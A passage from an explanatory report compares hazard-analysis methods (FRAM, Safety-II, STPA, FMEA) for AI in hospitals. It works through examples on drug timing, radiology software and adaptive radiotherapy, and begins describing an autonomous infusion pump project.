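| Output | What the function produces | An order for the drug |
| Precondition | What must be in place first, but does not start the function | The blood result is in the record |
| Resource | What the function needs or uses up | The doctor's attention, a free computer |
| Control | What guides or regulates the function | The hospital's treatment protocol |
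| Time | How timing affects the function | The 180-minute limit |

Unlike an input, a precondition does not start a function. A blood result can sit in the record for an hour without anyone examining the patient, because only the nurse's call prompts the examination.

A *coupling* links the output of one function to an aspect of another. The blood result, for example, feeds both the alert and the doctor's examination, so a slow laboratory can affect both. An aspect with no coupling can also be informative. In the Amsterdam programme as designed, Bos and colleagues found no control on the yearly evaluation of patients' outcomes. In the clinics, they found plenty of data on the children but no measures of how well the programme itself was working.

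The analyst then describes each function's *performance variability*, the ordinary differences in when and how precisely people or machines carry it out. In the basic version of the method, an output can come too early, on time, too late or not at all, and it can be precise, acceptable or imprecise. A call to the doctor might be on time but imprecise if the nurse gives the wrong bed number. Variability can come from within the function or from outside it, for example from bad weather or the output of an earlier function. Hollnagel's original scheme assumed that people vary often and widely, that organisations vary rarely but widely, and that technology is relatively stable, which is doubtful for AI agents.

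This information has to come from work-as-done. Bos's group built its model of the intended programme from 16 documents and ten interviews. They watched eight full outpatient visits and two evaluation sessions to see the actual work. They produced one model of the programme as imagined and four of it as done, because even the two newborn clinics needed separate models.

In the aggregation step, the analyst follows the couplings to see how variability in each function affects the functions downstream. ICAO illustrates this with making coffee. If someone puts the filter in crookedly, the filter and the powder may fall when the water goes in. Usually the person pouring checks the filter first, so the earlier imprecision does no harm. The same functions, coupled in the same way, can therefore lead to a good or a bad outcome, depending on conditions. FRAM analysts call a run through the model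 under one set of conditions an *instantiation*, and might compare a quiet Tuesday with a crowded Friday night.

Finally, the analyst recommends ways to manage the variability by damping combinations that could do harm and strengthening those that help. Examples of damping are checking the filter and requiring the laboratory to phone the ward when a result will be slow.

The analysis takes time. ICAO's guidance lists the need for detailed information as one of the method's limitations and describes the method as more effective for systems already in operation than for those at the concept stage. A hospital about to buy an AI model is between these stages, because it can study how the ward works now but must guess how the work will change once the alerts begin. Analysts also differ in how fully they carry out the steps.

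The diagrams can also be a weakness. Bracco and Ivaldi (2023), in *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide*, think that resonance is an apt metaphor for accidents in organisations, but that a web of hexagons may do little to help people picture how an accident develops. The finished diagram shows readers which functions are linked, but they have to be told which links matter.

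### A late treatment in which no step is late

In the hospital example, the shortest possible time from blood sample to drug is 30 + 0 + 5 + 10 + 15 = 60 minutes. The longest is 60 + 60 + 25 + 40 + 45 = 230 minutes. If durations are spread evenly within each range, the mean is 145 minutes, which leaves 35 minutes to spare. How many patients still get the drug late depends on whether the steps vary independently or together.

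Suppose that they vary independently, and that every duration within a step's limits is equally likely. The five ranges are 30, 60, 20, 30 and 30 minutes wide. The variance of an evenly spread quantity is its width squared, divided by 12, and the variances of independent steps add up:

variance = (30² + 60² + 20² + 30² + 30²) / 12 ≈ 558.

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 23.6 minutes. The 180-minute limit is therefore 1.48 standard deviations above the mean, and about 7% of a normal distribution lies above that point.

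The exact figure is close to this. A patient is late when the five steps together take less than 50 minutes off their combined maximum of 230, and the probability of that is

(50⁵ − 3 × 20⁵ − 30⁵) / (5! × 30 × 60 × 20 × 30 × 30) ≈ 0.072.

The subtracted terms remove impossible cases, in which a step would be faster than its minimum. About 7% of patients get the drug late.

Now suppose that one busy ward slows every step together. The nurses send samples down in large batches, enter vital signs late in the hour, take longer to notice alerts, and so on. Let *u* stand for how busy the ward is, from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and let each step take the same fraction *u* of its range on top of its minimum. The total time is then

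T = 60 + 170*u*,

and it exceeds 180 minutes when *u* is greater than 120/170, or about 0.71. That happens in 50/170 of cases, or about 29%.

At *u* = 0.75, for instance, the steps take 52.5, 45, 20, 32.5 and 37.5 minutes. The drug arrives after 187.5 minutes, although every step has at least five minutes to spare.

The share of late patients has roughly quadrupled, but the average is still 145 minutes and each step has the same spread of durations as before. A manager who reviewed each department's times separately could not tell the two hospitals apart. Neither could someone testing the AI model, since in both hospitals it flags the right patients within seconds of getting its data. To see the difference, someone would have to follow individual patients from start to finish.

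The two cases are extremes, and most wards would fall somewhere between them. Staff may also do better than the independent case if they hurry when they know a patient has already waited a long time. That coupling would damp the variability, and a FRAM analyst would want to know whether it exists.

The links between steps also affect which remedies work. If the hospital required nurses to enter vital signs within 30 minutes instead of 60, the longest possible time would drop to 200 minutes. The share of patients who get the drug late would fall from 7% to about 0.2% if the steps were independent, but only from 29% to 14% if a busy ward slowed them all. In the second case, the hospital might do better to give the alerts to a nurse who has no other patients, so that a busy ward no longer slows every step.

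A standard FRAM analysis would not produce any of these percentages. *System Hazard Analysis of a Complex Socio-technical System* (2014), which combines a modified FRAM with a more conventional hazard analysis, describes FRAM as a qualitative approach whose results could serve as inputs to risk analysis. ICAO says that only extensions to the method produce probabilities. Some of these extensions use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws random values for each function and counts the outcomes. ICAO adds that these probabilities can be hard to obtain and to compare with those from other methods.

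The standard method could describe how a busy ward affects all five functions while none of them tracks the total time. This description is less precise than the 29% figure, but someone has to notice the problem before there is any reason to do the second calculation instead of the first.

### Whether FMEA could find the same hazard

A defender of FMEA could object that a team need only list "treatment late" in the table as a failure mode, with a high severity score and "delays in earlier steps" as the cause.

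The objection is correct, but the team will have difficulty explaining the row or scoring its occurrence. In the table, "laboratory result late" would mean a result that took more than 60 minutes, and no result in the example takes that long. The other four steps also stay within their limits. To show how five steps within tolerance produce a late treatment, the team needs something that the FMEA form does not supply, such as a timing model, a simulation, records that follow whole patients, or a map of the couplings.

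In this example, adding up the accepted maximum times would also reveal the hazard. They total 230 minutes, so the limits allow a late treatment. An engineer would call this a flaw in the specification and might insist that the limits total no more than 180 minutes. No component has failed by the narrow definition used so far, but whoever set the limits did so without considering the whole process.

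Delays and other variation in real work are seldom so easy to add up. Hospitals often have no written limit for how long a nurse may take to read an alert, and some steps overlap or loop back, as when a doctor asks for a second blood test. Variation in precision can't be added to a time total, because a hurried entry of vital signs may cause no delay but give the model a wrong number. Tight limits can also be unrealistic, since cutting 50 minutes from the five maximums would put many ordinary days outside them. FRAM is more useful in these conditions, and analysts can add its findings to an FMEA as the missing explanation for the "treatment late" row.

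### Safety-I and Safety-II

FRAM developed alongside a broader argument about what safety is. Hollnagel wants to move beyond the view he calls *Safety-I*, in which a system is safe when as few things as possible go wrong. In *Safety-II*, safety is the ability to make things go right under varying conditions, so that as many outcomes as possible are acceptable.

Hollnagel and colleagues say Safety-I assumes that analysts can understand a system by taking it apart and that each part either works or fails. They think both assumptions are reasonable for a machine but wrong for a hospital, where staff constantly adjust their work to the patients and resources they have. For example, they say that if a clinic insisted on applying every line of a guideline of fifty or more pages to each patient with a headache, its staff would have almost no time left to treat anyone.

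The white paper also argues that when something goes wrong once in 10,000 times, Safety-I investigators study only that one case and not the 9,999 that went right. Safety-I measures safety by counting adverse events, so a perfectly safe system would have nothing to measure, and its managers would struggle to show that their efforts had achieved anything. Hollnagel and his co-authors therefore recommend studying ordinary work as well as accidents, and choosing which events to study by frequency rather than severity.

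In the hospital example, someone following this advice would study the patients who got the drug on time. They might find that experienced nurses often phone a doctor before the alert appears. A hospital that reviewed only its late treatments might never learn of this habit, and could easily lose it by telling nurses to wait for the AI. This seems the best practical argument for applying Safety-II to AI, since new software can remove a safeguard that nobody had written down.

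The two views are meant to complement each other. The white paper says that most adverse events are relatively simple, or can safely be treated as simple, and that familiar methods can handle them. It reserves the newer approach for a growing number of cases where those methods do not work.

### Whether Safety-I is a caricature

Leveson, who developed STPA, edited a book on resilience engineering with Hollnagel and David Woods in 2006, but has since become one of the sharpest critics of Safety-II. *Safety III* (Leveson, 2020) argues that Safety-I bears little or no resemblance to what safety engineers do now or have done for at least 70 years. *Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026), a later version for healthcare, goes through Hollnagel's comparison row by row and adds a column for standard safety engineering.

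| | Safety-I, according to Hollnagel and colleagues | Safety-II | Standard safety engineering, according to Leveson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety management | Reacts to events and to unacceptable risks | Tries continuously to anticipate events | Concentrates on preventing hazards, and also learns from accidents |
| People | Mostly a liability | A resource that makes the system flexible | Expected to be flexible and resourceful when hazards occur |
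| Accidents | Caused by failures and malfunctions | Happen in the same way as successes | Caused by linear chains of failure events |

Leveson's case is strong on the first two rows. Hospitals sterilise instruments without waiting for an outbreak, and engineers have long kept pilots in cockpits because people can deal with events that the designers did not foresee. The safety consultant M. Dominic Cooper makes a similar point in *The Emperor has no clothes* (2020), noting that since the 1960s analysts have used techniques such as task analysis to compare work-as-imagined with work-as-done.

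On the third row, however, Leveson's account of standard engineering is close to Hollnagel's account of Safety-I. Both say that engineers traditionally explain accidents by failures and that this is inadequate for complex systems. Safety-I as Hollnagel describes it is also less purely reactive than Leveson suggests, since it includes finding and removing risks in advance. It is therefore better described as an exaggerated account of standard engineering than as an invented one.

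Hollnagel's side has been unfair to Leveson in return. The white paper lists STAMP, the accident model behind STPA, among the models that assume investigators can trace every accident back to its causes and treat them. But Leveson says that her approach does not assume linear causes and that there is "no such thing as a root cause."

Leveson also objects that "things going right" is too vague to be useful. A chemical plant that met its daily production quota more often would have more things going right, even if it also released more toxic waste. Hollnagel's definition refers to "intended and acceptable outcomes", which would presumably exclude the pollution, but someone still has to decide what is acceptable. In Leveson's method, the people affected decide this by naming the losses they want to prevent.

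Leveson also says that she cannot make sense of the claim that things happen in the same way regardless of the outcome, and complains that Hollnagel gives almost no examples. One of her own cases would serve as an example. A nurse did not give a patient a certain drug before surgery. The nurse had never given it before similar operations, and the omission had done no harm. This operation was of a new kind that required the drug, but nobody had told the nurse, the usual handover did not include it, and the electronic record did not show whose job it was to give it. Everyone assumed that someone else had given it. The same behaviour had succeeded many times and then contributed to harm when the conditions changed, which is close to what Hollnagel means. Leveson recommends changing the procedures, the communication and the record system, and a FRAM analyst might well recommend the same changes.

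### What the evidence supports

Cooper argues that Safety-II and two related movements, Human and Organizational Performance and Safety Differently, consist of untested propositions. He found no peer-reviewed study showing that any of them reduced accidents or injuries. He also says that their advocates offer no new practical methods apart from FRAM, so if accidents fell at a company that adopted these ideas, nobody could tell whether the ideas or the older methods caused the drop.

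ICAO would reply that many publications, including peer-reviewed ones, confirm FRAM's value for analysing complex work and identifying hazards. Both statements can be true, because studies showing that FRAM can find plausible hazards in a diagram do not answer Cooper's question about whether it prevents injuries.

Cooper's point that Safety-II lacks supporting evidence is stronger than the evidence he offers against it. He cites deep-sea fishing, where captains have sole authority and keep fishing in ever more dangerous conditions, and where formal safety structures are associated with half the rate of fatal incidents. He calls the captains' behaviour resilience engineering in action. But the captains were not following a resilience engineering programme, and Hollnagel does not recommend letting people take whatever risks they like. The comparison is evidence for formal safety structures,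 which would stay in place under the approach in the 2015 white paper.

He also argues that a focus on success can make a poor record look good. The United States had about 125 million workers in 2019, of whom 5,333 died from injuries at work. If 99.9% of them had come to no harm, up to 125,000 could have died. This is a good reason to keep counting injuries, but it doesn't refute Safety-II, whose advocates want as many acceptable outcomes as possible and don't propose 99.9% as a target.

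Leveson's evidence for the alternative is similarly limited. She credits system safety engineering with aviation's very low accident rates, but well-funded regulators, standardised aircraft and highly trained crews could also explain them. None of these writers reports a trial comparing hospitals that adopted one approach with similar hospitals that adopted another.

The most serious objection to learning from success is that it may not reveal the risk of rare accidents. Operators used the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine with a dangerous design flaw, hundreds of times before it massively overdosed a patient. Studying those successful treatments might only have made the hospital more confident. Leveson argues that people often discover the limits of safe behaviour only by crossing them, and may not notice even then if nothing bad happens. For example, a nurse who skips a check a hundred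 times without consequence can come to believe that the check is unnecessary.

Hollnagel and his co-authors partly anticipated this. They advise readers to "remain sensitive to the possibility of failure" and warn about confirmation bias. Still, their advice to choose events by frequency instead of severity works better for problems that build up from day-to-day variation, such as the late drug, than for flaws that stay hidden until an unusual sequence of actions exposes them. An analyst looking for hazards in a new AI system has to consider both kinds of problem.

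### Who should limit the variation

The dispute about design has the most practical consequences. The white paper says that "safety cannot be managed by imposing constraints on normal work". Leveson replies that safety sometimes requires constraints. Nobody wants car brakes to vary in how they respond, and pilots with twenty seconds to save an aircraft need a procedure they already know. Airlines lock cockpit doors even though, in the Germanwings crash, a locked door kept the captain out while the co-pilot flew the aircraft into a mountain. She argues that other attacks would be more likely without the lock.

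The sentence in the white paper is wrong if read literally, for the reasons Leveson gives. The paper's closing pages are milder and call for methods "to manage performance variability rather than just constraining it". Leveson could accept that, since she says that people usually vary their work for very good reasons and that designers should make it safe for them to do so. FRAM's final step also allows constraints, because a time limit on entering vital signs is one way to damp variability.

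Leveson and many resilience engineers still disagree about how far to rely on people to make up for the design. According to *Safe by design* (2020), a blog post sympathetic to both sides, Leveson's view is that if a system needs human adaptation to stay safe, its designers have not finished their job. Many resilience engineers reply that designers can never finish it, because every design has gaps that people will always have to fill. They add that these adaptations usually help, but investigators tend to notice them only when they end badly.

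Both views have some truth, and Leveson's list of what people need in order to adapt partly reconciles them. People need to know that something is going wrong, have accurate information in time to respond, and have some action available that will help. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, trained operators tried to respond, but the tsunami had flooded electrical equipment in the basement and left them without working instruments.

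The hospital alert could also make it harder for staff to compensate for delays. A doctor called after 140 minutes might well make up much of the earlier delay by seeing that patient first. But if the alert gives only the patient's name and risk score, the doctor can't know that 40 minutes remain. Showing the time of the blood sample would be a small design change that would let the doctor make the kind of adjustment Hollnagel values.

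## STPA: unsafe control in adaptive radiotherapy and computer-aided diagnosis

If a doctor gets an alert but can't see how much of the 180 minutes remains, the doctor has the authority to speed up treatment but doesn't know when to use it. Analysts who use Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) look for this kind of mismatch. They treat safety as a control problem. People and machines have to keep the system out of hazardous states, and harm becomes possible when their control is missing, mistaken or late.

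### The four steps of STPA

The analysts first ask stakeholders which losses they want to prevent. These can include death, injury, a leak of private data or a damaged reputation. The analysts then list the system's hazards and invert each one to get a safety constraint. If the hazard is that aircraft fly too close together, the constraint is that they must keep a minimum distance. Further constraints cover what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to keep to about seven to ten hazards and to avoid the word "unsafe" in them, because the list is meant to define that word.

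The second step is to draw the *control structure*. A controller is a person, organisation or program that gives commands, called control actions, to something below it and receives feedback from it. Each controller has a process model, which is its information about what it controls, and a way of deciding what to do. An arrow in the diagram shows that a controller can send a command, whether or not anyone will obey it.

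In the third step, the analysts look for *unsafe control actions*, those that lead to a hazard in a particular context. A control action can be unsafe in four ways:

- The controller does not give it.
- The controller gives it.
- The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The controller stops it too soon or continues it too long.

Context matters because almost any command is safe in some situations. Braking, for example, is right when an aircraft is landing but dangerous when it is taking off. Analysts list an unsafe control action even if a safeguard exists, because STPA covers the worst case, in which the safeguard may not work.

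The last step is to write *loss scenarios*, which explain why a controller would give an unsafe command or how a safe command could go wrong before it reaches the controlled process. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an automatic brake controller that does not brake after landing. The wheels can briefly stop turning while the anti-skid function is working, so the sensor correctly reads zero wheel speed and the controller treats the aircraft as stopped, although it is still moving. Beginners can get stuck at this step, and Thomas (2025) offers a more formal procedure in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* to guide them and help reviewers find gaps.

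### Accepting an AI finding too early

In a hypothetical example, a radiologist reads chest scans with software that marks lung nodules and grades their risk. The software grades a 7 mm nodule as low risk, which is reasonable for that scan alone. A scan from the previous year, stored at another hospital, shows the same nodule at 4 mm. The radiologist would order more tests after seeing that growth. But the earlier scan takes three minutes to load, and the radiologist accepts the software's grade after two minutes, without having seen it.

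The loss is that a patient's cancer goes untreated for longer. The hazard is that a final report disagrees with the relevant images, old and new. The first constraint is that the report must agree with those images. The second is that if an earlier scan arrives after the report, the radiologist must learn of it in time to correct the report.

In the control structure, the radiologist controls the report and receives the images, the software's grade and the status of the archive as feedback. The head of department is above the radiologist and sets a target for how quickly reports go out. One of the radiologist's control actions is accepting the software's finding.

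| Way of being unsafe | Applied to "accept the finding" |
|---|---|
| Not given | The radiologist does not accept a correct high-risk finding |
| Given | The radiologist accepts a low-risk finding when the current scan already shows signs of cancer |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The radiologist accepts a low-risk finding before a relevant earlier scan has loaded |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Does not apply, because accepting takes one click |

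The context in each row has to describe the real situation. "When the radiologist wrongly thinks there is no earlier scan" would be a mistake in this table, because the radiologist's false belief is a cause and belongs in the loss scenarios.

A competent radiologist might accept the finding too early for several reasons. The screen may show the same empty panel whether no earlier scan exists or one is still loading. It may show a small loading symbol, which is easy to miss with forty patients waiting. The software may not indicate whether it compared the two scans, so the radiologist assumes it did. The department's rule may be to compare earlier scans "where available", which a radiologist can follow without waiting for a scan that is still loading. The hazard can also arise without anyone accepting the finding, if the reporting system automatically finalises reports after a set time.

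No component has to fail in any of these scenarios. The archive can deliver the scan within its agreed time, the software can grade the nodule as accurately as its makers promised, and the radiologist can follow the rule. A test of the software on stored scans would confirm its accuracy but would not check the order in which images reach the radiologist. The software may even have created the hazard by speeding up the reading. If reading a scan used to take five minutes, the earlier scan always loaded in time without anyone having to design a safeguard.

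The hospital could show different messages for "none exists" and "still loading", or block the final signature until the earlier scan has loaded. The analyst would then also have to examine the block, because if the archive is down while an emergency patient is waiting, a radiologist who cannot sign gives the control action too late. The block therefore needs an override.

### 496 unsafe control actions in adaptive radiotherapy

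Time pressure of this kind is normal in online adaptive radiotherapy, where staff scan the patient on the treatment table, revise the plan to fit that day's anatomy and treat straight away. *Safety and efficiency analysis of operational decision making*, an STPA study involving four centres, notes that staff must make planning and review decisions at the treatment console, and that these may fall to people who do not usually make them. Hindmarsh, Crowe and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, consider STPA particularly suited to work that involves automation or time-sensitive decisions. STPA is still uncommon in radiotherapy, and only six of the studies in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* used it.

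One of the larger published examples is *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*, by a team at Massachusetts General Hospital. The hospital's equipment came from several vendors, and the team wanted to design its workflow and quality checks around the risks. The team mapped how staff and machines interacted and combined the maps into one control structure. Physicists then identified 496 unsafe control actions for 119 control actions.

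The team prioritised 239 of these (48.2%) because staff had only a low or medium chance of detecting them. FMEA also uses detectability, whereas Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking results by the losses they could lead to. The most common cause was staff accidentally leaving something out (20.1%), followed by rushing (17.2%) and a lack of training (15.9%). The most common consequences were delays (26.8%) and repeated work (13.5%), both far milder than a wrong dose. Requiring staff trained in adaptive treatment would address 28.9% of the causal scenarios, and oversight by physicists would address 19.9%.

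### How many of these are failures under another name

The team concluded that most of the unsafe control actions came from interactions between users and the system, not from system failures. This does not mean that most involved no component failure, because "failure" as used so far covers people as well as equipment. If a procedure requires a therapist to check a contour and the therapist forgets, a human component has failed, and an FMEA team could list this as "check omitted".

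Rushing is harder to classify, because a physicist who reviews a plan in three minutes has not departed from any specification unless the hospital set a minimum time. Lack of training could be a failure by the hospital if its rules required the training, or an ordinary condition if nobody had decided what training the new job needed. The 496 unsafe control actions therefore include some that involve a component failure and some that do not, and the published percentages do not show how many are in each group.

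STPA's developers do not claim otherwise. Slides from INCOSE, a professional body for systems engineers, show unreliable behaviour and unsafe behaviour as overlapping circles. They assign FMEA to behaviour that is unreliable but safe, and STPA to all unsafe behaviour, including the overlap. The diagram understates what FMEA covers, since the radiotherapy teams described earlier used it to list many unsafe events, but it correctly shows that STPA includes failures.

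A more serious criticism is that "accidental omission" barely explains anything, since it restates the unsafe control action that a therapist does not check the contour. Leveson and Thomas want each scenario to explain why the controller acted as it did, and they mark one of their own examples as unfinished because it stops too early. A finished scenario might be that the screen moves on to the next task without showing that the check is still outstanding. This would suggest changing the screen, whereas "omission" tends to suggest more training.

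Still, STPA makes omissions harder to overlook, including those that FMEA could have recorded, because the analyst has to ask what happens if each control action is missing. In the study by Shebl and colleagues, FMEA teams overlooked several types of incident that involved omitted doses.

### Design guidelines for computer-aided diagnosis

*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) uses STPA to design an interface. Its control structure has a clinician, a diagnostic AI and a module that explains the AI's output. The clinician runs the system, asks for clarification, verifies the diagnosis and makes the final decision. The researchers left out data quality, algorithmic failures and the imaging equipment to concentrate on the interaction.

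They identified five hazards, 12 unsafe control actions and 22 loss scenarios. In one scenario, an explanation is technically correct but does not match how the clinician thinks about the case, so the clinician misreads it. They turned each unsafe control action into a requirement on the controller and grouped the results into six guidelines, which they built into a prototype.

| Guideline | Problem it addresses | Feature in the prototype |
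|---|---|---|
| Make explanations clear | Misread explanations | Structured panels and a summary written by a language model |
| Show the system's status and reliability | Delayed output or unclear confidence | Status indicator and confidence score |
| Explain on request | Incomplete understanding | Buttons and interactive questions |
| Encourage appropriate trust | Accepting or dismissing the AI too readily | Prompts to reflect and verify |
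| Keep explanations consistent | Conflicting explanations | Score for agreement between explanation methods |
| Limit mental effort | Decision fatigue | Simple layout with patient details included |

This traceability is useful because a developer who wants to remove a prompt can look up why it is there. The hazards are weaker. The first is that the clinician relies too heavily on the system, which is a cause located in one component under Leveson and Thomas's rules. Inverting it gives the constraint that the clinician must not rely too heavily on the system, which nobody can check without knowing how much reliance is too much. A hazard about the patient's report, as in the radiology example, gives a constraint that a hospital could audit.

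Where analysts draw the system boundary also affects which hazards they find. Hagiwara and colleagues write that their procedure ensures coverage of the full space of human–AI interaction failures in this workflow, although they accept that no analysis can guarantee completeness. An archive that delivers an earlier scan late would probably fall outside their control structure, even though the delay can change how a clinician uses the AI.

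The researchers tested only part of the design. They ran AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, on 40 photographs of skin lesions and compared methods for explaining its output. Two of the methods highlight the regions of the image that influenced the model. On average, the area that both methods highlighted was 13% of the area that at least one of them highlighted. A second pair of methods, which score the importance of medical concepts, agreed better, with an average similarity of 0.70 on a different scale.

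The researchers proposed that agreement of 0.4 or less should count as low and could trigger a warning. But the variance of the first measure was 0.01, which makes the standard deviation 0.1, so the threshold is

(0.4 − 0.13) / 0.1 = 2.7

standard deviations above the average. Nearly every image would trigger the warning, and clinicians would probably learn to ignore it. In the paper's illustrative case, a score of 0.363 prompts a clinician to take a second look at a confident diagnosis of melanoma, yet that score is far above the average for the test images.

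Hagiwara and colleagues acknowledge that no clinicians took part, that several methods can agree on an explanation of a wrong answer, and that disagreement among them does not mean a diagnosis is wrong. They also warn that clinicians might rely on the language model's summary without reading the underlying explanations, which would recreate the original hazard. Their proposed guidelines are sensible, but the test does not show that they make diagnosis safer.

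### Adapting STPA to machine learning

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three AI systems and used the experience to write a guide called Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE). The lead author carried out the analyses, and the co-authors reviewed them.

| System | Who supplied information | Stage of use |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning of sepsis in premature infants, in the Netherlands | Two people who had helped build it | Running in the background, unseen by clinicians |
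| Insulin dosing by reinforcement learning, in Canada | Two reinforcement learning researchers, over several months | Research |
| Text-to-image models for planning videos | Eight interviewees and a workshop of 15 participants | In use by artists |

For each system, the lead author analysed three stages separately, such as preparing the data, building the model and using it. Each stage of the text-to-image analysis took 10 to 12 hours, not counting the interviews and the workshop.

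One hazard in the sepsis analysis was that the training data might include measurements taken only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. A model trained on them might partly learn to detect the doctor's suspicion, which would defeat the purpose of an early warning. The model could still appear highly accurate on held-out data from the same hospital, because that data would contain the same clues. According to the analysis, such problems came from developers not consulting doctors about how the data arose.

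The text-to-image analysis found hazards in how teams worked together. For example, a safety team with too many reviews might not finish its filter requirements on time, so the product team would launch with thresholds from an earlier product. Each filter could still perform as specified. By contrast, most of the hazards in the insulin pump itself were malfunctions or wrong commands, such as a faulty glucose monitor, and an FMEA team would probably have listed many of them too.

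Rismani and colleagues had difficulty deciding who controls whom. If doctors can ignore the sepsis alert, it is feedback to them. If the hospital requires them to act on it, the alert becomes a control action, and the AI moves above the doctor in the diagram. Leveson and Thomas say that such mistakes seldom affect the results much, since the analyst will consider a missing alert either way. That is probably true of the list of scenarios, but the AI's position in the diagram also affects whom the hospital holds responsible when an alert is wrong.

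The researchers also found it hard to draw boundaries around a text-to-image platform that people can use for almost anything, so they chose one use, making a storyboard for a client. They had to allow for models that change after deployment through retraining or wider use. They say the results depend on the analyst's values and choices, and recommend that several analysts compare their lists. They checked their hazards against published research and with experts, but nobody could compare the predicted hazards with incidents in patients because two of the systems were not yet guiding treatment.

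### Where STPA and FRAM part

Both STPA and FRAM can represent people, software and delays. In STPA, the analyst starts with what must not happen and examines whether the designed control structure can prevent it, whereas in FRAM the analyst starts with everyday work and examines how its normal variations might combine.

In the radiology example, an STPA analyst would soon ask what stops a radiologist from signing too early. A FRAM analyst would describe loading, grading, reading and signing as functions and study how long each usually takes. The FRAM analyst might find that experienced radiologists open the next patient's scan in advance so that the earlier images have time to load. That habit would not appear in a control structure drawn from the software's design documents, and an update that let radiologists open only one patient at a time would end it.

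STPA would be the more direct method for the drug that had to arrive within 180 minutes. The analyst would write the time limit as a constraint, look for the controller responsible for it, and find that each department controls only its own step. FRAM would be better at showing why a busy ward slows all the steps at once.

### Whether STPA is sufficient

The strongest case for using STPA alone is in Leveson and Thomas's handbook. They write that in every comparison with older methods, including fault trees and a variant of FMEA, STPA found all the scenarios the others found and many more, at lower cost. In some cases, an accident had already occurred without the analysts' knowledge, and only those using STPA found its cause. The method covers both component failures and unsafe interactions, and a team can begin before the detailed design exists. Its developers also describe the four types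 of unsafe control action as "provably complete".

The claim about the four types is plausible, because a controller either gives a command or does not, and a command it gives can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But analysts can still miss hazards when the set of categories is complete. The radiotherapy team's 119 control actions and four types make 476 combinations, so its 496 unsafe control actions average about one per combination. If ten yes-or-no conditions could affect whether a command is safe, each combination would have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible contexts. Analysts have to choose which contexts to consider, and they cannot consider a control action missing from their diagram.

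The handbook compares STPA with methods that look for failures or deviations, so its comparisons do not show that STPA finds everything FRAM would. Rismani and colleagues point out that describing every relationship as control and feedback leaves little room for shared decisions or social influence. Two radiologists who informally check each other's difficult cases do not fit easily into a control hierarchy.

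A defender of STPA could reply that an analyst can watch radiologists at work before drawing the control structure. Leveson and Thomas allow controllers at the same level to exchange information, and their loss scenarios include procedures that become inadequate as conditions change. Once an analyst knows about the habit of opening scans early, they can use STPA to represent the disappearance of that habit as a scenario and produce a requirement to prevent it.

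This reply is partly convincing. STPA can represent most hazards that an analyst knows about, but its steps do not require anyone to observe ordinary work, and an analyst short of time may rely on the official description. STPA is the better starting point for a system that exists only on paper, because there is no everyday work to study. When a hospital is adding AI to a job that staff already do, it makes sense to observe that job first, with FRAM or otherwise, and to base the control structure on what staff actually do.

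## An autonomous infusion pump in intensive care

An infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. In intensive care, nurses set that rate and adjust it as the patient's condition changes. From 2018, a British project called SAM examined what could go wrong if a pump made some of those adjustments itself. The autonomous pump was only a proposal, but the nursing work around it already existed, so the project could start by studying that work.

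According to the University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)*, the project studied the clinical system rather than the technology itself. The project team included human factors consultants, staff of NHS Digital (then the health service's technology body), safety researchers from York and clinicians at Royal Derby Hospital.

### The unit and the proposed pump

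*Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration* (Furniss, Nelson and colleagues, 2020) describes a 20-bed unit with about one nurse per patient. Doctors wrote prescriptions on paper. Nurses programmed "smart" pumps, which compared each dose with a library of limits. A very sick patient could be on 10 to 20 infusions at once.

Medication errors were the main reason to automate infusion pumps. *Human Factors of Using Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Sujan, Furniss and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate of 237 million such errors a year in England, causing more than 700 deaths. The paper adapts the car industry's scale of driving automation, which runs from level 0 (none) to level 5 (full). The smart pumps already in use were at level 2. A level 5 pump would start from a clinical guideline, learn how the patient responded to the drug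 and adjust the treatment to suit.

The project's example was an invented patient, a 68-year-old with type 2 diabetes whose pneumonia had led to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The patient needed insulin to control blood sugar. The case had three versions, each with more automation than the last.

| | Manual | Automated | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the patient, drug and prescription | A nurse checks about 70 pieces of information | Barcode scans | Barcode scans |
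| Starting the infusion | The nurse programs the pump and presses a button | The pump programs itself, with no final human confirmation | As in the automated version |
| Adjusting the insulin | The nurse reviews blood sugar results and follows a protocol | The pump follows a protocol and calls the nurse if known factors make it unlikely to work | The pump measures blood sugar continuously and adapts the protocol to the patient, within set limits |

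The Health Research Authority's *Safety assurance of autonomous IV medication management systems (SAM)* summarises the original plan, which was to try existing safety analysis methods on a prototype fed with simulated data. The analysis in the project's papers is mostly based on the written case instead.

### What 26 people expected of it

Between May and November 2019, the project's researchers interviewed 13 hospital staff, five technology developers, four former intensive care patients and four people who worked on regulation or standards. Each interview took 20 to 45 minutes. *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Sujan, White and colleagues, 2022) reports the results. It lists the unit as having 16 beds, not 20.

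People in every group thought AI could make care safer, for example by preventing mistakes in calculating doses. Staff worried about losing the skills they would need if the pump stopped working. They also worried about blame. One nurse imagined a patient dying because a drug had not been running, and doubted that a coroner would accept "the pump didn't tell me". All four patients said they had valued the nurses' company, and one would have felt lost with only machines, however well they worked.

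The developers and regulators were not very worried about the rules. One participant guessed that about 80% of existing practice for medical devices would apply equally to AI. The main gap they saw was that regulators were used to approving products that stayed the same, whereas a pump that learns would keep changing.

The interviews are useful as evidence about the existing job, because a nurse who has adjusted insulin for years knows things about it that a developer is unlikely to find in a protocol. They are not evidence of how a pump like this would behave, since nobody interviewed had used one.

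### Three methods and what each brought out

The project used FRAM and two methods closer to conventional safety engineering.

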